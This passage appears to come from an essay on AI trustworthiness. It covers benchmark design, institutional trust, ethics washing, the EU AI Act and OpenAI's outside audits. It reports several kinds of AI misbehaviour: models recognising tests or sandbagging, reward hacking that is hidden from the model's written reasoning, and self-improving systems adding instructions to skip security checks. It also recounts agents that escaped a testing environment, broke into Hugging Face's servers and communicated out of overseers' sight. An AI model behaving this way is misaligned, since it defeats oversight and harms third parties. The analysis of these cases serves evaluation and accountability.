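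The proportions of different cases in a benchmark matter as much as their range. Suppose an agent handles 99 per cent of routine applications correctly but only 60 per cent of those in which someone tries to deceive it. If 2 per cent of the benchmark's cases involve deception, the agent will score about 98 per cent. If 20 per cent of the bank's applications come from fraudsters, the agent will be right only 91 per cent of the time, and its error rate will be almost five times that on the benchmark. Many of the scenarios used by Qi and colleagues are deliberately hostile, so they have the opposite bias. Their results are useful for finding weaknesses, but not for predicting how often an agent will fail in ordinary use.

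The marking scheme can also reward the wrong behaviour. If every refusal counts as safe, an agent that refuses every request gets full marks for safety. Qi and colleagues avoid this by treating the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure of reliability. However, they detect such refusals by looking for typical wording and a small number of tool calls, which they admit is a rough method.

### Models that recognise a test

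Behavioural tests are based on the assumption that a system behaves the same way in the test as it would elsewhere. Volkswagen's diesel cars did not, because their software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution until the tests ended. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model might come to do something similar without anyone intending it.

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's output and training makes high-scoring output more likely. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) argues that working out what the grader rewards is a reliable way to score well under almost any scoring rule, so models may learn to do it generally. It cites an earlier finding by Schoen and Nitishinskaya that OpenAI's o3 reasoned more about graders as its training went on. The paper measures how much a model's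 behaviour depends on what it believes about the grader. A model whose behaviour depended only on the task would act the same whatever it believed about the grader. The paper applies this measure to four versions of o3, from early to late in a training run that included no safety training.

If a model recognises tests, it could make the evidence misleading in a way that more testing would not correct. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of real cases, but recognises 80 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will find misbehaviour in about 1 per cent of their cases. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind will make them more confident in that figure without bringing it closer to 5 per cent.

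A model might also deliberately perform *worse* in a test. If it recognised a test of dangerous knowledge and gave poor answers, the tester could conclude that it was harmless. Google's report has a section on this possibility, and on models' awareness of being evaluated, in its assessment of chemical and biological risks.

The threat does not apply to ordinary scoring software that turns an applicant's income and debts into a number. Such software cannot recognise a test, although the people who run it might treat a test specially. For an agent, the bank would do well to compare its behaviour in tests with records of its real work. A large difference would suggest that the tests were too easy to recognise.

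### Indicators that stop tracking what they stood for

Even if a system does not detect that it is being tested, its makers can undermine the test by optimising the indicator instead of the property behind it. Suppose a regulator judges a bank's fairness by comparing approval rates between groups. The bank could make the rates match by approving more people in group B for loans of £50 each, but group B would still be short of credit.

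Something similar can happen to the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer, which is one of the main sources of evidence about them. Testers read this reasoning for signs of *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task, such as altering the tests that its code has to pass. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

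Over the run, features of the solutions that go with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common, but terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning. Anyone who relied on the frequency of those terms would have thought the problem was disappearing. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

Suppose there were 100 hacks at the beginning and the number rose in line with those features, to 126. The model would have mentioned 89 of them at the beginning and 80 at the end. A tester who found every hack the model mentioned, but no others, would have reported about a tenth fewer hacks, although the actual number had risen by about a quarter.

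The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any model Google released, so it does not show how large the effect would be elsewhere. But there is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the effect, because in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the process that applied the penalty, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

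Removing the penalty does not guarantee that the reasoning is a faithful record. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark for that ability did not yet exist. A system can therefore pass every test available at its release and still have an ability that makes one of those tests less reliable.

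Testing is harder when AI systems improve themselves by changing their own instructions and tools. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* reports research in which the scores used to decide whether to accept a change rose while externally judged correctness fell. In another experiment, researchers planted misleading tasks in a benchmark, and the system then added a standing instruction to skip a security check on websites. Later versions kept the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further development on a clean benchmark.

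One precaution is to keep some tests out of the improvement process, so that neither the developers nor the system can optimise for them. The bank could let its engineers use one set of past applications to reduce the gap between groups A and B, and give a different set to a tester who reports only whether the software passed. The tester would need new applications from time to time, because engineers who resubmitted the software often enough could learn from her verdicts which changes helped it pass.

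## The people and institutions behind the system

When a bank has an outside tester check its scoring software, the bank still chooses and pays the tester and decides whether to share the result. A refused applicant who wants to know whether the software is fair therefore has to judge the bank and the tester too. Several writers conclude that trust should be placed in, or withheld from, these people and the regulators who supervise them, rather than the software.

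### Trust in whoever is behind the machine

On one familiar view, a woman who trusts a bridge not to collapse really trusts the people who built it and those who maintain it. Freiman distinguishes two versions. On the strong version, she trusts only the people. On the weaker one, she trusts the bridge too, but a closer look shows that she also trusts the people.

Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, describe a "duality of trust", in which people both rely on a technology and trust its supplier. They see an AI system as part of a larger arrangement of people, laws, institutions and social norms. This matters for opaque systems because a bank that uses a model nobody can understand has decided to accept unexplained decisions, which its applicants might not have accepted.

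Someone can use a product while distrusting the company that made it, because trust can rest on evidence of past performance, on a feeling that the supplier shares one's values, or on confidence in the rules the supplier has to follow. A person who thinks a chatbot company is greedy may still trust its chatbot because it has worked well for them, or because they trust the regulator.

Researchers have paid less attention to institutions than this account requires. Duenser and Douglas reviewed 172 papers that discussed trust in connection with ethical principles for AI. Of these, 108 dealt with transparency and explainability, 23 with accountability, and only 8 with contestability, people's ability to challenge a decision. The papers came from a collection on design patterns for responsible AI, so they probably lean towards things engineers can build.

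*On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability* (Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, *Moral Philosophy*, 2025) extends the idea of trust between people to machines by analogy. A doctor who trusts a model's output implicitly trusts the process that led to it, and so the people who designed that process. Those people belong to a network that includes producers and regulators, so trustworthiness is a property of the network, not of the machine alone. Calling a model reliable is a convenient shorthand, but it leaves out the people whose work made it reliable.

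A user can have good reason to rely on a system's output without knowing anything about the people behind it, as the owner of Baron's alien recipe device does. Knowing about the network of people and institutions mostly helps users judge how the system will perform in the future. A company can replace the model behind a product overnight, and the old model's record is then weak evidence about the new one. Users have to consider whether the company would test the replacement and tell them if it was worse.

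A network can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. If a biased score results from the developer's data, the bank's settings and the regulator's neglect, each party can blame the other two. Caltagirone and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not settle who is legally responsible. To help a refused applicant, it would have to specify what each party owes her. For instance, the developer might owe her an honest statement of the software's error rates, and the bank might owe her a way to appeal.

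Onora O'Neill sets a stricter standard for evidence. In *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* (2018) and in earlier lectures, she argues that the aim should be well-placed trust, meaning trust in those who are competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand, rather than more trust. The investors who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, would have done better to trust less. Anyone who wants to be trusted should therefore give others evidence they can use to judge these qualities. A bank that publishes 200 pages of technical documentation is being transparent, but most applicants cannot use it. A short report by a tester whom the bank cannot dismiss would help them more.

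### A good product from a bad company

Suppose two companies sell software that detects fractures. Company A's software reads 95 out of 100 scans correctly, but the company lied about where it got its training data and hides complaints from hospitals. Company B's software reads only 75 out of 100 correctly, but the company discloses this and warns hospitals not to use it on children.

If independent tests confirm the figure of 95, a radiologist has good reason to rely on Company A's detector today. A patient with a broken wrist gets the right diagnosis even if the company is dishonest. The detector's readings seem trustworthy and the company's lies seem to matter, but we could not say both if trustworthiness belonged only to the network. It is better to judge the detector and the company separately, so that the radiologist can rely on the readings while refusing to take the company's word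 for the next version.

She should do the reverse with Company B, believing its warnings but not relying on its detector. O'Neill's account gives the right result here, because honesty without competence is not enough. Company B is trustworthy as a source of information about its product but not as a supplier of diagnoses.

It is harder to judge a system separately from the company behind it when the only tests are the company's own. Suppose a detector's true accuracy is 80 per cent. A dishonest company tests it on 20 different sets of 50 scans and publishes only the best result, which will typically be around 90 per cent by luck alone. Each test may have been sound, and the published figure may be accurate for those 50 scans. A hospital can correct for this only if it knows about the other 19 tests, so the value of the technical evidence depends on the honesty of whoever releases it.

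### The charge of ethics washing

Critics of trustworthy AI often suspect that companies use the phrase to avoid regulation. Freiman lists tactics that ethicists have identified. A company can keep an ethical debate going while it develops its product, so that strict rules come late or never. It can also regulate itself while lobbying against new laws, or pick whichever principles justify what it already does.

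Two members of the European expert group, the philosophers Thomas Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, wrote in 2020 that the few ethicists among its 52 members had been "nothing but a fig leaf". The accusation was unusually serious because it came from inside the group. Metzinger had already called the story of trustworthy AI "a marketing narrative invented by industry". He had worked on a set of red lines, uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state, but the published guidelines called them "critical concerns" instead.

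Metzinger also argued that good technology does not make its owner good. An unethical government with robust AI will be more effective at behaving unethically. The requirements list partly addresses this, since it includes fairness and accountability as well as robustness. But a government that applies the list to itself can satisfy the technical requirements and ignore the others.

Caltagirone and colleagues share Ryan's worry that calling a system trustworthy shifts responsibility away from its makers, and Duenser and Douglas add that developers could use this to avoid accountability. Freiman reports Joanna Bryson's reply to developers who cite complexity to avoid responsibility. She argues that institutions are also complex and autonomous, yet people hold them to account, often using records of who did what and why. She thinks software companies should answer for accidents, as car makers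 do.

In Dorsch and Deroy's experiment, the word "trustworthy" itself hardly affected how much people blamed the AI. The worry that companies could use the word to avoid blame is reasonable, but their contracts and lawyers probably help them more.

Defenders of the term have other replies. Freiman cites Weydner-Volkmann and Feiten, who think that talking about trust in technology draws attention to lay people who could be harmed by attacks or misuse. Braun, Bleher and Hummel ask the sceptics not to oppose the project. Another possible reply is that people also misuse the word "organic" on food labels, and the usual remedy is a stricter rule about who may print it. Even Metzinger called the European initiative the best platform available anywhere at the time for the next phase of the discussion.

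Later events have also partly answered his criticism. The EU's AI Act, which refers back to the guidelines, bans social scoring, one of his red lines. The Act does not apply to military systems, so it leaves governments to decide whether to respect another of his red lines. If the guidelines were meant to prevent regulation, they failed, although industry may still have influenced what the Act contains.

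### Whether principles change conduct

Reading ethical principles may not change how people behave. For *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 scenarios that called for ethical decisions. They told some participants to take into account the code of ethics of the ACM, a leading professional body for computing. The code made no observable difference to their answers.

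The study was too small to rule out a modest effect, and the participants were only imagining what they would do. Reading a code once is also different from working under one. A doctor who breaks her profession's rules can lose her licence, whereas a developer who ignores the ACM's code can usually keep working. Duenser and Douglas similarly think that AI principles will have limited effect without penalties and bodies to enforce them.

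For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed people who worked on AI ethics in the technology industry. The interviewees described firms that had ethics policies but organised their work around launching products. Ethical harms were hard to express in the numbers managers used, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the work depended on. Employees who raised concerns often put their careers at some risk. Interviews like these can explain why principles fail to change a product, but not how often that happens.

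In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the safety and security promises the companies had made to the US government. The average score was only a little over half of the available points, and 11 companies scored nothing for protecting their models from theft. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent. The scores reflect what companies had made public, so a company that kept a promise without disclosing it would have lost points, though a promise that outsiders can't check is of little use to the public.

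Vague promises are hard to check. In 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. Tech Brew summarised reporting by the *New Yorker* in April 2026 that the team received only 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware, before the company dissolved it. An earlier commentary, *OpenAI #8*, says that OpenAI broke the commitment. OpenAI said in a 2024 letter that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team, and that it was keeping the pledge.

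Both figures could be correct if the rest of the computing power went to safety work elsewhere in the company. To check, people would have to agree on what counts as safety work and then inspect the company's records. Even staff may be unable to do this. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* quotes a former employee who could never tell what the company had promised on safety or whether it had kept the promise. That is one person's recollection, but it describes what happens when nobody is named as responsible for a commitment.

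### Trustworthiness in the EU AI Act

The AI Act turns some of the European principles into duties that authorities can enforce. Under its first article, its purposes include promoting the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI and protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. It bans a few uses and treats others, including credit scoring and recruitment, as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible. The organisations that use these systems also have duties, so in this respect the law follows the institutional view.

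It follows that view less closely on checking compliance. For most high-risk uses, including the bank's, the provider assesses its own compliance, and no outside body has to approve the system first.

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that the EU conflates trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. Under the Act, a provider must reduce the risks of a high-risk system until it can judge the remaining risks acceptable. The system may then go on the market, and official language presents it as trustworthy.

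Experts can judge a risk acceptable without giving the people who bear it any reason for trust. Suppose a welfare agency's software wrongly stops 1 claim in 500. The agency and the developer may think this acceptable because staff make as many mistakes. But a claimant may want to know how quickly the agency corrects errors and whether it admits them, which the error rate doesn't measure. Acceptability is also a yes-or-no decision at a given time, while trust comes in degrees and can grow or collapse as people see how an institution behaves.

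Laux and colleagues doubt that the EU AI Act can bring about the trust it aims for. Caltagirone and colleagues note that Laux and colleagues see the emphasis on trustworthiness as a strategy to get people to use AI more. If the public assumes that any system meeting the law's threshold is fully trustworthy, some people will trust systems more than they should.

A legislator could reply that a law needs a threshold. An inspector can decide whether a system meets listed duties, but not whether a claimant ought to trust the welfare agency. This is a good defence of the duties, but it does little to justify calling a system that meets them "trustworthy". The Act would lose little by using the word "compliant" instead. Caltagirone and colleagues recommend that new rules focus on the problems of AI's reliability rather than on ways to increase trust.

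In late 2026 the Act is only partly in effect. The bans have applied since February 2025, and duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to start on the same day, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

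### What the public thinks of AI companies

If trust in AI is partly trust in its suppliers, surveys should cover them as well as the technology. Some did in 2026, and the answers were mostly unfavourable. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a poll in which CNBC and Generation Lab asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 which of nine named executives they trusted to act responsibly on AI.

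| Executive | Company or role | "Don't trust" |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Karp | Palantir | 81% |
| Peter Thiel | Investor | 79% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 71% |
| Elon Musk | xAI | 70% |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | 69% |

Satya Nadella of Microsoft scored highest, and only 35 per cent said they trusted him. The question suits the institutional view because it concerns responsible conduct rather than whether the products work. But some of those who chose "don't trust" may never have heard of the person, and it is sensible not to trust a stranger with something important. A low score can also reflect an executive's politics as much as his record on AI.

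Hale (2026) reports in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five people in Britain are not fans of the AI giants. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* shows, however, that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) describes surveys in Europe and the United States in which people distrust both the technology and the executives who promote it.

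Like polls about AI itself, these polls cannot show whether the distrust is deserved. But they suggest that companies cannot rely on their own reputations to win trust in their systems. When most young adults do not trust Altman to act responsibly, his assurance that a model is safe will not reassure them much, even if it is true, so they would need to hear it from someone else.

### OpenAI and its outside investigators

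In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR relies on donations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. It therefore has less reason to please a company than a paid tester would, but it still needs the company's permission to examine its systems.

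According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. They focused on a single week in July. The report says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

The US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) questioned the audit in a letter to Altman on 9 September, citing press reports that OpenAI had dictated its terms and limited the data to that week. Other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, where OpenAI's agents had apparently communicated for weeks. Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had refused the investigators anything.

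METR's statement and the senator's complaint can both be true. A report can describe the week it covers accurately, with nothing important cut, and still leave out what happened in other weeks. The hospital that sees one test out of 20 has the same problem. A company may have innocent reasons for a narrow scope, though, such as wanting a quick answer.

Three weeks after the letter, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the incident, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, managed safety programmes.

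OpenAI says an investigation found a pattern of violations of its rules on sensitive information. It told Forlini that the violations were clear, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. In a statement quoted by ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

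The researchers give a different account. Korbak says the company told him, orally but not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Wang says she was told she was fired for opening an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety before its near-term interests. In their joint letter, they deny leaking concerns to the press or doing anything improper in dealing with METR.

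Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published the specific violations and the researchers' accounts give only their side. A company that holds powerful models and private data needs to control who sees what, and it could hardly let auditors in if it thought its staff were careless. But a rule about sensitive information is easy to enforce selectively against people who work with auditors, because they handle such information all day.

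The effect on outside evidence depends more on what the remaining employees believe than on who is right. An evaluator with six days on site relies on staff to say which records exist and where the problems are. Staff who fear for their jobs will answer the questions they are asked and volunteer nothing. According to the letter, colleagues have become afraid to speak. If OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, it could reduce that fear by letting an independent person examine those grounds and publish a conclusion.

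METR's position has improved over the years. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was not an audit, because it had neither adequate access nor any right to disclose what it found. METR (2025) stated that it reviewed OpenAI's tests of an open model under a nondisclosure agreement and needed the company's approval to publish. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR now wants investigations with deep access to models and training data, which could take weeks or months, to find out whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour.

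OpenAI has continued to work with METR, although the dismissed researchers feared it would use their case to end that work. On 16 November the company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would work inside it as assessors. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

But Altman had promised outside researchers the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of this. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that it does not meet the pledge, but welcomes OpenAI's choice of credible partners when nobody was forcing it to do anything.

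A company can stop doing anything it does voluntarily. Blumenthal wants a law requiring independent audits. Such a law would let an evaluator publish an unwelcome finding without risking its access to the next model. Somebody would still have to appoint the auditors and decide what they may see. If a public authority did this, a refused applicant or a worried user could at least vote against the politicians in charge of it.
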